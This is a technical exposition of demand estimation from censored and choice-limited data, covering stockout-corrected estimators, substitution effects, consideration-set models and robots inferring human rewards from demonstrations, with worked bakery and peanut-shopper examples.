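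Hssaine and Sinclair (2024), in *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem*, measured how much the two crude methods raise costs and found that more data did not fix either one. They simulated 500 days at each of two stock levels, with demand spread evenly from 0 to 100 units and a missed sale costing nine times as much as an unsold unit. The best order was 89 units. When the higher stock level was about 95, orders based on the Kaplan–Meier estimate cost 0.1% more than the best order, compared with 11% more for treating sales as demand and 7.7% more for dropping sold-out days. When demand had a long upper tail, treating sales as demand cost 13% more and dropping sold-out days cost 22% more.

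The estimator assumes that demand had the same distribution throughout the 100 days, so an analyst looking for a change in demand must estimate it separately for the periods before and after the change. The estimator also treats each product in isolation, but some of the demand for a sold-out product shifts to other products, as Wang and colleagues point out in their work on vending machines.

The assumption most open to doubt is that the day's demand was unrelated to how many loaves the baker put out. He can partly check this by comparing the days with two loaves out to the days with four. Nobody wanted a loaf on a quarter of the days in each group, and the shares of days with a demand of one also match. A mismatch would have refuted the assumption. He can't check demands of two or three this way, because on the days with two loaves out he sold both whether customers wanted two or three.

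### Above the highest stock level

On 15% of days at least four people wanted a walnut loaf, but the records do not show how many. The Kaplan–Meier estimator gives no estimate beyond the highest stock level, and a fitted curve gives one only because the analyst assumed its shape. Mean demand is therefore at least 1.70, but the records set no upper limit on it.

The baker may not need to know. Hssaine and Sinclair study the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must choose how much to order before seeing the day's demand. Each missed sale costs b and each leftover unit costs h. The best order is the smallest quantity that covers demand on at least a share ρ of days, where

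ρ = b / (b + h)

If demand at and above the highest past stock level, λ, can follow any pattern, enough data will provably reveal the best order when P(D < λ) is at least ρ. When P(D < λ) is lower, some loss is unavoidable even with unlimited data, unless the seller already knows that the best order is no more than λ.

For the walnut loaves, λ is 4 and P(D < 4) is 0.85. If a missed sale costs three times as much as a leftover loaf, ρ is 0.75 and the best order is three loaves, however high demand is on the busiest days. If it costs nine times as much, ρ is 0.90 and the best order is at least four loaves, but the data don't determine the exact number.

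In the unresolved case a seller can still limit the damage. Suppose the baker is sure that the best order is no more than ten loaves, and that a leftover loaf costs £1 and a missed sale £9. Hssaine and Sinclair's formula gives an order of six. If demand on the busy days is really four, he bakes two loaves too many and loses an average of £2 a day compared with the best order. He loses the same amount if it is really ten. No other fixed order has a smaller worst-case loss, and staying at four could cost him £3 a day. Without some upper limit on the best order, the worst-case loss would have no limit either.

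The reasoning so far treats 0.85 as exact, but it is an estimate from 60 days with four loaves out. Hssaine and Sinclair's algorithm allows for sampling error by adding a margin, which is about 0.13 for 60 days at their experimental settings. That margin is too wide to establish that the true value is above 0.75 or that it is below 0.90, so the algorithm would fall back on ordering four in both cases. The baker would need about 95 days with four loaves out to settle the first case and about 380 to settle the second. Extra days with two loaves out would not help, because the algorithm uses only the days with the highest stock.

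The Kaplan–Meier estimator produced poor order quantities when the best order was above the highest stock level. In the simulation where the best order was 89, lowering the highest stock level to about 70 raised the estimator's worst-case loss to three times the unavoidable minimum. The hedging algorithm's worst-case loss stayed within 5% of that minimum.

### When stock follows an unrecorded forecast

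If the baker puts out more loaves whenever he privately expects a busy day, the censoring is informative and the Kaplan–Meier estimate can be wrong. Chen and colleagues show that this can leave an analyst unsure even about demand levels that appear many times in the records.

In their opening example, either one customer a day wants an item or nobody does. In the long run, the log contains

- 20% of days on which it reveals that nobody wanted the item,
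- 20% on which it reveals that one person did, and
- 60% on which the shop had none to sell, so that it reveals nothing about demand.

On the revealed days, the odds of zero demand against a demand of one are 1:1. To say anything about the other 60%, the analyst must assume some limit on how different they are. Chen and colleagues use a number Γ (gamma), which is 1 or more. At each level of demand, they take the days on which demand got that far and compare the odds that it stopped there on the hidden days with the same odds on the revealed days:

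1/Γ ≤ (odds on hidden days) / (odds on revealed days) ≤ Γ

When Γ is 1, the hidden days are like the revealed ones, and the result is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Γ does not measure how often the shop sells out, so a shop that sells out on most days can have a Γ of 1 if it chose its stock without any information about demand.

Suppose Γ is 11. The odds of zero demand on the hidden days can then range from 1:11 to 11:1, so between one-twelfth and eleven-twelfths of those days had no demand, or 5% to 55% of all days. Adding the 20% of days with revealed zeros puts the overall chance of zero demand between 25% and 75%.

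The best action changes within this range. Placing an order costs 0.30, an unsold item 0.20 and a missed sale 0.80.

| Chance of zero demand | Expected cost of ordering one | Expected cost of ordering none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

At either end of the range, the wrong choice costs an extra 0.25. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 0.50, exactly where the two actions tie, so any Γ above 1 leaves the best action uncertain here.

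A million more days of records would estimate the three percentages very precisely at 20, 20 and 60, but would not show whether the chance is 0.25 or 0.75, because both predict exactly those percentages. Chen and colleagues call the resulting loss data debt. It is the smallest worst-case loss that one fixed ordering rule can guarantee, compared with the best rule for someone who knew the true distribution of demand. The data debt here is 0.25. Tossing a coin to choose between the two actions would halve the worst expected loss, but would not remove it.

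Real logs are finite, which adds an error on top of the debt. More records do reduce this added error. The number needed grows in proportion to Γ and to the inverse square of the error the shop will accept, so halving the acceptable error takes about four times as many records.

Data debt depends on the decision as well as the data. If a missed sale cost 2.00 instead of 0.80, ordering would be best across the whole range from 0.25 to 0.75, and the debt would be zero even though demand would be just as uncertain.

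Looking further ahead can have the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues consider a two-day example in which the chance that someone wants an item is between 0.35 and 0.65 each day. The item costs 0.70 and a missed sale costs 1, so for either day alone it is best not to order. But an unsold item keeps until the second day, and the chance that someone wants it on at least one of the two days is between 0.58 and 0.88. Because this range includes 0.70, whether to buy an item at the start depends on the exact chance, which the log does not determine.

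The same bound applies to the walnut loaves. Demand above two is hidden on the 20 days when the baker put out two loaves and sold both. If Γ is 3, demand was exactly two on between about 4 and 13 of those days, and the mean of demand capped at four lies between 1.60 and 1.81. Without the bound, the mean lies between 1.52 and 1.92. The plain sales average is 1.52, which would be right only if nobody had been turned away on any of those 20 days. The estimate of 1.70 is fairly robust here because the baker had four loaves out on most days.

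### Choosing Γ and checking it

Analysts cannot estimate Γ from the sales log, because Γ describes days when the log does not show true demand. Setting Γ too low can produce a narrow range that excludes the true demand distribution. In one simulation, Chen and colleagues used a Γ of 1.5 when the true value was 3. With 100 records, their estimated range contained the true distribution 98.5% of the time, but only because the range was still wide. With 1,000 records, it did so 25.4% of the time, because the range had narrowed around the wrong answer.

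A high Γ is safer, but it can make a shop prepare for demand that does not exist. Chen and colleagues took real grocery sales from periods without stockouts, hid some of them and tried 27 combinations of costs. The true odds ratio was at most about 7. Raising Γ from 1 to 10 reduced the average loss in 11 combinations, increased it in 3 and made no difference in 13.

An audit can replace some of the guesswork. The manager first writes down how much he plans to stock. A random draw then decides whether the shop will instead stock enough to meet any likely demand that day. Because the plan was recorded first, the analyst can tell on which of the overstocked days the shop would have run out, and see what demand was on those days. If the manager chose which days to overstock, his private forecast would influence which days the analyst sees.

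In each of 500 runs of a simulated audit, 1,600 such observations were enough to prove which ordering rule was best, although they did not fully determine the distribution of demand. The shop was already using that rule, so the audit confirmed its choice but produced no savings. The simulation left out the cost of collecting the observations.

Some businesses cannot overstock. *Spatial Supply Repositioning with Censored Demand Data* (Jiang, Sun and Shen, 2025) studies car-sharing companies, whose fleets are fixed. A company can fill one district with cars to see how many people want them, but only by taking cars from other districts, which hides demand there.

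### Hourly stock records in FreshRetailNet-50K

FreshRetailNet-50K, the Chinese grocery dataset that Wang and colleagues published, has hourly stockout labels taken from warehouse stock records. It contains 50,000 series, each for one product in one store, across 863 perishable products.

Wang and colleagues first used a model to estimate demand during the out-of-stock hours from data on the other hours, promotions and weather. They then trained a second model to forecast demand from the completed series.

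Nobody knows the true demand in an out-of-stock hour, so the researchers tested the first stage on hours when the product was available. They hid those sales in patterns that matched real stockouts and compared seven models' estimates with the hidden figures. The best model, TimesNet, detects repeating daily and weekly cycles. Its absolute errors added up to 27.62% of true sales, but it overestimated the total by only 1.43%. SAITS underestimated the total by almost 60%, so filling in the gaps does not always remove the bias.

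This test has the weakness that Γ describes. Wang and colleagues could copy when stockouts tend to happen, but not causes missing from the data. If strawberries ran out one afternoon because a nearby school held a fair, demand in the missing hours was probably higher than on an ordinary afternoon with the same weather and discount. A model that does well on artificially hidden hours may still underestimate demand in hours like these.

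They also measured the correlation between how often a product was out of stock and its estimated demand. With raw sales as the estimate, it was −0.57, because stockouts reduce sales. With TimesNet's estimates, it was 0.07, which they count as success. But heavy demand causes stockouts, so the true correlation may well be positive, and zero is not obviously the right target.

Forecasts improved moderately overall, and the gain varied with how well a product sold. These are the results for one forecasting model, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, trained either on raw sales or on demand that TimesNet had filled in. A negative bias means the forecasts were too low.

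| Products | Error, raw sales | Error, filled-in demand | Bias, raw sales | Bias, filled-in demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.75% | 29.02% | −7.37% | +2.58% |
| Fast sellers | 27.95% | 23.03% | −11.46% | +0.87% |
| Slow sellers | 37.04% | 37.33% | −1.72% | +7.78% |

Filling in the missing demand removed nearly all the bias and about a sixth of the error in forecasts for fast sellers, but made forecasts for slow sellers slightly worse. Slow sellers go most hours without a sale even when the shelf is full, so a model has little to learn from and tends to fill in too much. Wang and colleagues scored all these forecasts only on periods without stockouts, so they measured the improvement when the product was available but not how close the filled-in figures came to the demand that the shops lost.

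Without stock labels, an analyst has to guess when stockouts happened. *InvEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to develop ordering rules, relies partly on retail data without reliable daily stock figures. It infers likely stockouts by comparing sales with expected sales, and raises the expected figure when a product is on display, in a mailing or discounted. This reduces the downward bias in demand estimates if the shelves were empty. But sales will also fall below expectations if customers have lost interest in a product. A method that treats this shortfall as a stockout will add demand that no longer exists and hide a real change in preference.

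## Allowing for substitutes and unnoticed options

A customer who finds one loaf sold out may buy another, so a stockout can raise the sales of a product that stayed in stock. Suppose a bakery sells two loaves, A and B, to 100 customers a day, with logit weights (exponentiated utilities) of 4 for A, 2 for B and 4 for buying nothing. With both loaves in stock, A sells 40, B sells 20 and 40 customers buy nothing. If the baker makes no A, the probability of choosing B rises from 2/10 to 2/6, so B sells 33.3 even though customers' preferences haven't changed.

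Now suppose A is on the shelf only in the morning, and half the customers come in the morning and half in the afternoon. A sells 20. B sells 10 in the morning and 16.7 in the afternoon, or 26.7 in all. Of the 20 afternoon customers who would have bought A, 6.7 bought B instead and 13.3 bought nothing.

In the sales book, B outsells A by a third, although A has twice the weight. Doubling A's sales to make up for the missing half-day brings A back to 40 but leaves B at 26.7, so estimated demand is 66.7 loaves when only 60 people wanted one. Vulcano, van Ryzin and Ratliff (2012), in *Estimating Primary Demand for Substitutable Products from Sales Transaction Data*, call this double counting, because the 6.7 displaced customers count once as lost buyers of A and again as buyers of B. Airlines have long used the same proportional rule for fare classes closed for part of a month. The error can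 be large. Studies that Vulcano and colleagues cite found that 15% to 55% of airline passengers who could not get their first choice bought another ticket from the same airline, and that shops kept about 45% of such customers.

### Reassigning sales to first choices

Vulcano and colleagues estimate first-choice demand, or what each product would have sold if everything had been in stock. They use expectation-maximization, a general method for incomplete data. It starts with a guess, uses it to fill in the missing data, makes a better guess from the completed data, and repeats.

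In the bakery, the first guess comes from raw sales of 20 for A and 26.7 for B. The baker also knows that 60% of customers buy a loaf when both are in stock, so if buying nothing has a weight of 4, the weights of A and B must add up to 6. Dividing 6 in proportion to sales gives 2.6 for A and 3.4 for B.

The morning's sales need no correction, because both loaves were available. In the afternoon, the guess implies that a customer who found only B bought it with probability 3.4/7.4, so 16.7 sales mean about 36 customers. With a full shelf, 9.3 of them would have chosen A and 12.4 would have chosen B. Adding the morning's sales gives first-choice demand of 29.3 for A and 22.4 for B, and these figures give new weights.

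| Round | First-choice demand for A | First-choice demand for B | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sales | 20.0 | 26.7 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 29.3 | 22.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 34.4 | 21.0 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 37.1 | 20.5 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Limit | 40.0 | 20.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For any number of products, let V be the total weight of all products, V_S the total weight of those in stock during a period, and v₀ the weight of buying nothing. First-choice demand in that period is

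- for a product in stock: its sales × (V_S + v₀) / (V + v₀)
- for an absent product j: total sales × vⱼ / (V + v₀) × (V_S + v₀) / V_S

Each round fits the recorded sales at least as well as the one before, but the procedure can settle on a local optimum instead of the best solution overall.

The method needs a record of what was available in each period. Without one, it would treat A's zero sales in the afternoon as evidence that customers saw A and declined it. Such records are often wrong. Vulcano and colleagues cite a study of a large American retailer that found 65% of 370,000 inventory records inaccurate.

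Outside knowledge of market share is necessary because the shop does not count the people who buy nothing. The bakery's sales are consistent with 50 customers in the morning and 50 in the afternoon, with a weight of 4 on buying nothing. They fit equally well with 35 customers in the morning, 25 in the afternoon and a weight of 1. Two-thirds of A's displaced buyers switch to B in the second account, compared with one-third in the first. First-choice demand for the day also differs, at 40 for A and 20 for B in the first account and 34.3 and 17.1 in the second. Vulcano and colleagues' remark that all such solutions imply the same first-choice demand for the shop's own products is therefore true of periods when everything is in stock, but not of the bakery's afternoon. Still, when they gave the method a market share that was wrong by 10% or 20% in a simulation, its estimates of first-choice demand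 had a relatively small bias.

In another simulation, five products were on sale over 15 periods, and the best-liked ones became unavailable first. The least-liked product was always in stock and sold 26 units. The method attributed 14.5 of these to customers whose first choice was unavailable and estimated first-choice demand at 11.4, against a true expected figure of 11.2. Across the five products, the method's typical error was 9.4 units, compared with 26.9 for filling each gap with the product's average sales in other periods. The test favoured the method because the simulated customers followed the logit rule and the method had the correct market share.

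Vulcano and colleagues also applied the method to eight weeks of sales of six similar products at a retail chain. It fitted the recorded sales closely and implied that 69% of the people whose first choice was one of the six had left without buying any of them. Nobody had counted the people who left, so the fit to sales does not confirm the figure.

The method assumes that the weights are the same in every period but lets the number of customers vary freely. Suppose that customers really come to like B more at midday, so that its weight doubles to 4 and it sells 25 in the afternoon. These sales fit perfectly with 75 customers and unchanged tastes, so the method will estimate the afternoon's first-choice demand for A at 30, when only about 17 of the 50 actual customers would have chosen A from a full shelf. Vulcano and colleagues suggest fitting separate weights to separate stretches of time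 if tastes may have changed. Each stretch must include periods when A and B were on sale together.

### When nobody knows what ran out first

Shao and Kleywegt (2020) point out in *Joint Estimation of Discrete Choice Model and Arrival Rate* that a worker who counts a vending machine's stock only at refills cannot tell how many customers were offered the full range and how many the reduced one, even if only one product sold out.

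Suppose a machine holds one packet of A and plenty of B, with the same weights as the loaves. Two customers come, and the worker finds that one A and one B have sold. If A sold first, the probability is 4/10 × 2/6, or 13.3%, because the second customer could not buy A. If B sold first, it is 2/10 × 4/10, or 8%. The likelihood of the record is the sum, 21.3%. With three products and eight customers, there can be 1,680 sequences. Earlier researchers either limited themselves to two or three stockouts per refill or sampled from the possible sequences.

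In October 2026 Wang and colleagues, who wrote the vending-machine study (not the team behind the Chinese grocery data), showed how to compute the sum exactly without listing the sequences. They replace the queue of customers with a set of independent clocks, one for each product and one for buying nothing. Each clock ticks at random, at an average rate equal to its option's weight. Once a product's clock has ticked as many times as there were packets, they ignore its further ticks. The order of the remaining ticks has the same probabilities as the order of customers' choices, because under the logit rule a stockout leaves the odds among the other options unchanged.

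At any given clock time τ, the products are independent of one another. A product with packets left contributes the probability of exactly as many ticks as it had sales. A sold-out product contributes the probability of at least as many ticks as it had stock, just as a sold-out day did for the walnut loaf. What remains is to add up over clock time:

L = (1 + Σθⱼ) × ∫ P(N₀ = m) × ∏ P(Nⱼ = xⱼ) × ∏ P(Nₖ ≥ yₖ) dτ

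Here θ is an option's weight divided by the weight of buying nothing, and N is a Poisson count of ticks with mean θτ. The number of people who bought nothing is m, sales are x and starting stock is y. The sum and the first product run over products with packets left, and the second product runs over those that sold out. The formula again gives 21.3% for the two-customer machine, and it remains a single integral however many products there are.

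If the operator does not know how many people came, the method averages over the possible numbers, assuming the same average number of people between one refill and the next. It then needs no market-share figure, provided the machine holds at least two products. Before anything runs out, the operator can learn from sales only how fast each product sells. After A runs out, people who would have bought it either switch to B or leave, so the operator can infer from the extra sales of B how many people are inclined to leave. In the bakery, assuming equal numbers in the morning and afternoon would rule out the explanation with 35 and 25 customers.

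Wang and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data. With 50 products, 500 refills and half of all products selling out between refills, the typical error in a product's weight was 2.9% when the number of customers was known. Ignoring the stockouts gave an error of 26.5%, and increasing the number of refills from 200 to 500 did not reduce it. At the largest scale they tried, 2,000 products and 2,000 refills, the method took under ten minutes even when the number of customers was unknown, and the typical error was 1.9% or 2.8%, depending on how often products sold out.

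Estimates from small data sets were much less accurate when the number of customers was unknown. With ten products, 200 refills and a quarter of products selling out, the typical error was 39%, compared with 6% when the number was known. A crude model that ignored stockouts but used the true average number of customers reduced the error from 39% to 15%. A cheap sensor that counts people at the machine might therefore help more than a better estimator.

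Assuming a steady flow of customers also changes how a real shift in taste affects the estimates. If the weight of B doubles at midday, the bakery's sales fit 33 customers in each half of the day instead of 50, with only one in ten wanting nothing when the shelf is full. The analyst would miss the change in taste and conclude that the shop has few customers and that they are very keen on bread.

### Options that were in stock but overlooked

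Stock records show what people could have bought but not which options they looked at. Vulcano and colleagues faced this problem with bookings for an airline with two daily flights on one route. The bookings were consistent both with travellers comparing the two flights and with each traveller considering only one. If travellers compared both, their method estimated that 42% of first-choice demand was lost. If each considered only one, it estimated that 33% was lost for one flight and 86% for the other.

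Researchers usually deal with unnoticed options by asking people what they considered, or by assuming that something affects what people notice but not what they like. Advertising is a common candidate, but it can also make people like a product more. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) avoids both approaches by using a pattern in how demand responds to prices.

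If everyone compares two insurance plans and minds an extra dollar equally whichever plan charges it, prices affect their choices only through the difference in price. A $1 rise in the price of plan 0 therefore moves as many people to plan 1 as a $1 rise in the price of plan 1 moves to plan 0. The same symmetry holds for any two products in a larger range under the logit rule and many others. In a logit model with price coefficient β, for example, both effects equal β times the product of the two market shares.

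Now let plan 0 be the default, the plan people keep if they do nothing. With probability μ, a person wakes up and compares the plans. This probability depends on the default's price, p₀. Writing s for market shares and s* for shares among people who are awake,

s₀ = (1 − μ) + μs₀*

s₁ = μs₁*

A rise in the default's price pushes some awake people to plan 1, and it also wakes others. A rise in the price of plan 1 affects only those already awake. Subtracting one effect from the other cancels the part that comes from comparing prices:

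∂s₁/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂p₁ = (dμ/dp₀) × s₁*

Dividing both sides by s₁ gives the proportional change in attention:

(dμ/dp₀) / μ = (∂s₁/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂p₁) / s₁

Suppose that of 1,000 people, 750 have the default and 250 have plan 1. A $1 rise in the default's price moves about 25 people to plan 1, but a $1 rise in plan 1's price moves only 10 the other way. Dividing the gap of 15 by the 250 people on plan 1 gives a 6% rise in attention from the extra dollar on the default. This could be a rise from 50% of people paying attention to 53%, or from 80% to about 85%. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone pays attention if the default becomes expensive enough, and add up the proportional changes in attention between the current price and that price. Few data sets contain such high prices, so in practice they assume that attention follows an S-shaped logistic curve. In principle, two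 different default prices are then enough to find the level.

They also consider a model in which each product's chance of being noticed depends on its own price and features, and a hybrid of the two models. All three models assume that the unrecorded causes of noticing a product are unrelated to the unrecorded causes of liking it. This assumption is doubtful where people look for the kind of thing they already like.

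The test detects inattention only if attention changes with price. If half of customers never look at rival plans, regardless of the default's price, both price effects are halved but remain equal. Symmetric responses are therefore not evidence that people noticed everything.

In a laboratory check, participants chose repeatedly from known subsets of ten goods. The researchers then applied their model to the choices without the list of what had been available. The model accurately recovered how often each good had been available and the preferences they would have estimated with the list. An earlier version of the study, *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams, 2017), reports that conventional models made errors 2.5 times as large as this model's in predicting how the price of one good affected demand for another. The experiment confirms that the calculation works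 when goods are missing. It is weaker evidence about goods that people could have chosen but overlooked, because the experimenters controlled which goods were missing.

The 2017 version also used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some users hotels in random order. A hotel's position in a random list is unrelated to its quality, so it should affect whether people notice the hotel but not how much they like it. The model's estimates showed this pattern even though Abaluck and Adams had not built it into the model. When they fitted the model to hotels in positions three to ten, it also predicted which ones would gain most from moving to the first two positions.

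The main application is Medicare Part D, the American prescription drug insurance programme for older people, in which over 90% of members stay in the same plan from one year to the next. A model in which everyone compares all plans can explain this only by a strong reluctance to switch. In the 2017 version of the paper, the estimated cost of switching in such models was $1,000 to $1,400 per person. Allowing for inattention reduced the estimate to between $0 and $300, which suggests that most people who stayed were not expressing a preference for their plan.

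The difference matters for a proposal to move members automatically into cheaper plans, with the right to opt out. If people stay in their current plans because switching is a burden, they will opt out. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimate that moving everyone would bring negligible benefit on average, because people would still have to get used to a new plan, and that burden would cancel out small savings. They estimate large benefits from moving only those who would save at least $300.

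A change in taste can look like a change in attention. Suppose everyone compares plans every year, and the default insurer raises its price in the same year as a scandal over unpaid claims. If the price rise drives 10 people away and the scandal another 15, the analyst sees the same 25 departures as before and infers that attention rose by 6%. The method is reliable only if prices vary for reasons unrelated to taste.

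### Following the same person

*Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) uses repeated choices instead of price responses to infer which options a household considers. A household that buys only cereals A and B, week after week, probably considers only those two, while one that also buys C probably considers all three.

Repeated purchases can help distinguish a product that some households don't consider from one that households like less. Suppose that half of households consider cereals A and B, the other half consider A, B and C, and each household picks at random every week from the cereals it considers. C then has a sixth of the market in any one week. It would have the same share if every household considered all three but liked C less. The probability that a household buys C three weeks running is half of (1/3)³,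 or 1.9%, if only half of households consider it, and (1/6)³, or 0.5%, if they all do. The first probability is higher because purchases of C are concentrated in the households that consider it.

Aguiar and Kashaev prove that at least three choices per household can reveal both how common each choice set is and how people choose within it. They need no assumption about the form of tastes, and tastes may be related to what people consider. They do assume that

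- each household's choice set stays the same throughout,
- every option in it has some chance of being chosen each time, and
- given the choice set and the recorded facts, a household's tastes on one occasion are unrelated to its tastes on another.

The choice sets must also produce sufficiently different patterns of purchases. Ten cereals allow 1,023 choice sets, so the researcher needs either a long series of purchases or a reason to think that only a few sets occur. Aguiar and Kashaev applied the method to scanner records from American households and found that choice sets for breakfast cereal varied substantially, and that ignoring this variation biased estimates of how strongly buyers respond to price.

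The basic model depends heavily on the third assumption. If half of households have a lasting dislike of C, they will buy it as rarely as households that have never noticed it, and the model will leave C out of their choice sets. Aguiar and Kashaev give an extension that allows some lasting differences in taste. A change in taste partway through can cause the same error. If a household buys A for months, goes off it and then buys only B, its choices depend on one another over time, and the model can attribute that dependence only to choice sets.

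A shift in taste that affects everyone is less of a problem, because the model lets the spread of tastes differ from week to week. But this also means that a change in what households notice can appear as a change in taste. If shops move C to eye level in June and more households start to notice it, the estimates will tend to show a new liking for C, because the model must keep the households' choice sets fixed.

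### Bounds with fewer assumptions

Barseghyan and colleagues assume much less about attention in their study of unobserved choice sets, the source of the college and commuting examples. They specify how people value options, but assume nothing about how choice sets form except that each has some minimum size. What people notice may therefore depend in any way on what they like. Because they assume so little, they get only partial identification, a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate.

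Suppose a shop sells three loaves, and every customer considers at least two of them. Nobody then buys their least favourite, because they are also considering a loaf they prefer. If 30% of customers buy loaf C, at most 70% can rank it last. More generally, with J options and a minimum choice set of k, everyone buys one of their J − k + 1 favourites. This is ordinary revealed preference when k equals J, and purchases give no information about preferences when k is 1.

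Barseghyan and colleagues applied the approach to households' choices of car insurance deductible, the part of a claim that the household pays itself. They found that low risk aversion could explain the choices if households considered only some of the deductibles on offer, and that explaining the choices of more than three in four households required assuming such a limited set. An analyst who assumed that everyone had compared every deductible would have needed another explanation, such as stronger risk aversion.

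Such cautious bounds seldom show that tastes have changed. If each loaf is ranked last by a third of the bakery's customers, the assumption allows any sales pattern in which no loaf has more than two-thirds of the market. Loaf A's share could fall from 60% to 10% while C's rose from 10% to 60% simply because customers noticed different loaves, without any change in their rankings.

The bounds can also be wrong if an analyst pools years in which tastes differed. Suppose that in the first year everyone likes A best, then C, then B, and that 90% buy A and 10% buy C. In the second year everyone's ranking is reversed, and 90% buy B and 10% buy C. If one set of rankings has to fit both years, at most 10% of customers can rank A last and at most 10% can rank B last. The analyst will conclude that at least 80% rank C last, even though C is everyone's second choice in both years.

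## Inferring goals from behaviour when options were limited

Economists usually have thousands of purchases to learn from. A household robot may have only a few demonstrations from one person, and must work out from them what the person wants. One approach is Bayesian inference. The robot gives each possible reward a starting probability, then raises or lowers it according to how likely that reward made the person's choice:

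P(θ | c) ∝ P(θ) × exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), summing over every option c′ in the choice set C

Here θ is a candidate reward function, r(c) is the value it assigns to the choice c, and the fraction is the logit rule. IRL researchers call a person who follows this rule Boltzmann-rational. The rule is an assumption about behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we cannot get assumptions of this kind from observation.

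The choice set appears only in the denominator, but it determines what we can infer from a choice. Someone carrying a cup of coffee at a slight tilt looks careless if they could have kept it level, but careful if they could barely keep it from tipping over. In robotics, the options are usually trajectories, or whole sequences of movements. In the standard maximum-entropy method, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes, the denominator covers every trajectory possible from the starting point, including many that the person never thought of or could not have carried out.

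### The peanut purchase

In the earlier example, the peanut shopper saw the flashy packet but missed the better-value one. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that she likes good value or that she likes flashy packets. Under each hypothesis, she values the packet she prefers one unit more than the other, and β is 2.

A shopper who sees both packets buys the flashy one with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, if she likes flashy packets, and with probability 0.12 if she likes value. Buying it therefore raises the probability that she likes flashy packets from 0.50 to 0.88. If she saw only the flashy packet, she would have bought it either way, so the probability stays at 0.50.

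If a robot wrongly assumes that a shopper saw both packets, more purchases make its mistake worse. Each purchase multiplies the robot's odds that she likes flashy packets by about 7.4, so after three purchases it is over 99% sure that she does.

The robot does better if it allows for not knowing which options she saw. Suppose it gives a 50% chance that she didn't see the plain packet. The probability of her purchase is then 0.94 if she likes flashy packets (the average of 0.88 and 1) and 0.56 if she likes value (the average of 0.12 and 1). Dividing 0.94 by the sum of the two gives a 0.63 probability that she likes flashy packets.

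What happens after that depends on whether she overlooks the packet by chance on each visit or has a lasting blind spot. These are the probabilities of "likes flashy" after a run of flashy purchases:

| Purchases in a row | Saw both packets | 50% chance of overlooking the plain packet on each visit | 50% chance of never noticing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
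| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.56 |

In the last column, a longer run eventually makes the robot less sure of her taste. Even someone who likes flashy packets would buy the plain one about one time in eight if she knew it was there, so ten flashy purchases in a row suggest that she didn't know, in which case she would have bought flashy packets whatever her taste. If she bought a plain packet after three flashy ones, the probability of "likes flashy" would rise from 0.63 to 0.98, because the plain purchase would show that she had known about both packets and still picked the flashy one three times out of four.

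The 50% figure must come from a source other than these purchases, such as the packet's position on the shelf or economists' methods for estimating consideration sets.

### Five kinds of wrong choice set

Freedman and colleagues used simulations to find out which mistakes about the choice set do the most harm. They classified the mistakes by how the robot's assumed set overlaps with the person's real one, and by whether the person had access to the best option in either set.

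| Class | Robot's assumed set | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Lacks some real options and includes some false ones | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too large | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Lacks some real options and includes some false ones | No | 2.06 |

There is no class B1, because if the robot's assumed set of options only omits options the person had, it cannot contain one the person lacked. The study also left out cases where the person does something outside the assumed set, since the robot can then detect the error and fall back on a safe default.

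The tests used four gridworlds, which are simulated maps of 20 by 20 squares. The robot starts in the top left corner and moves one square at a time for up to 35 steps. It can move diagonally. The goal is in the bottom right corner, and some squares contain lava. The reward is a weighted sum of reaching the goal, touching lava and spending time on the map. The robot is given the weight on the goal but not the other two.

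For each class and map, Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of choice sets from the routes that would be best under at least one possible reward. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in their own set. The robot then inferred the reward twice, once with the person's real choice set and once with the wrong one, and planned a route each time. Regret is the true reward lost by using the wrong set, so it is negative when the mistake helps.

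The median regret was zero in every class, because a wrong choice set often did not change the robot's route. The high mean in class B3 came from a few very bad outcomes. The worst had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half the mean over 24 tests. The figures of 2.06 and 0.23 therefore reflect the risk of a very bad outcome more than the typical result.

The disasters occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. In one example, the person can choose only between two long routes through lava and picks the one with slightly less. The robot's set contains that route but not the worse one, and its other routes are all shorter and cross less lava. The robot therefore infers that the person likes lava and long journeys, when the person wants to avoid both.

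In class B2 the robot's set includes everything the person could have done. If the person had at least two options, the robot can see that they turned down something worse, which gives partial protection. In a similar example from this class, the robot correctly inferred that the person disliked lava but wrongly inferred that they wanted the journey to last.

Freedman and colleagues also tried a more realistic mistake on a fifth map. The simulated person took "goal" to mean the place where a route must end, and so never considered a route that avoided the lava but stopped elsewhere. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected this route. This error about a single option led to a regret of 0.67.

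### When errors cancel, and when they do not

Classes A1 and A2 have equal and opposite mean regrets because of a symmetry between mistakes. When a person would demonstrate the same route from either of two choice sets, X and Y, anything the robot loses by assuming X when the truth is Y, it gains in the same amount by assuming Y when the truth is X. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is therefore zero if both mistakes are equally likely. A mistake can help because a single demonstration may mislead the robot even when the robot interprets it correctly.

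These conditions seldom hold outside a simulation. Designers tend to assume that people have more options than they do, so the two mistakes are not equally common. The peanut shopper example also fails the other condition, because if she cares about value, she would choose differently once she saw both packets.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set when in doubt. A larger set is more likely to include all the person's real options, which makes the disastrous class B3 less likely and the apparently harmless class A2 more likely. The evidence that class A2 helps is weak, though, because its mean regret was −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.49.

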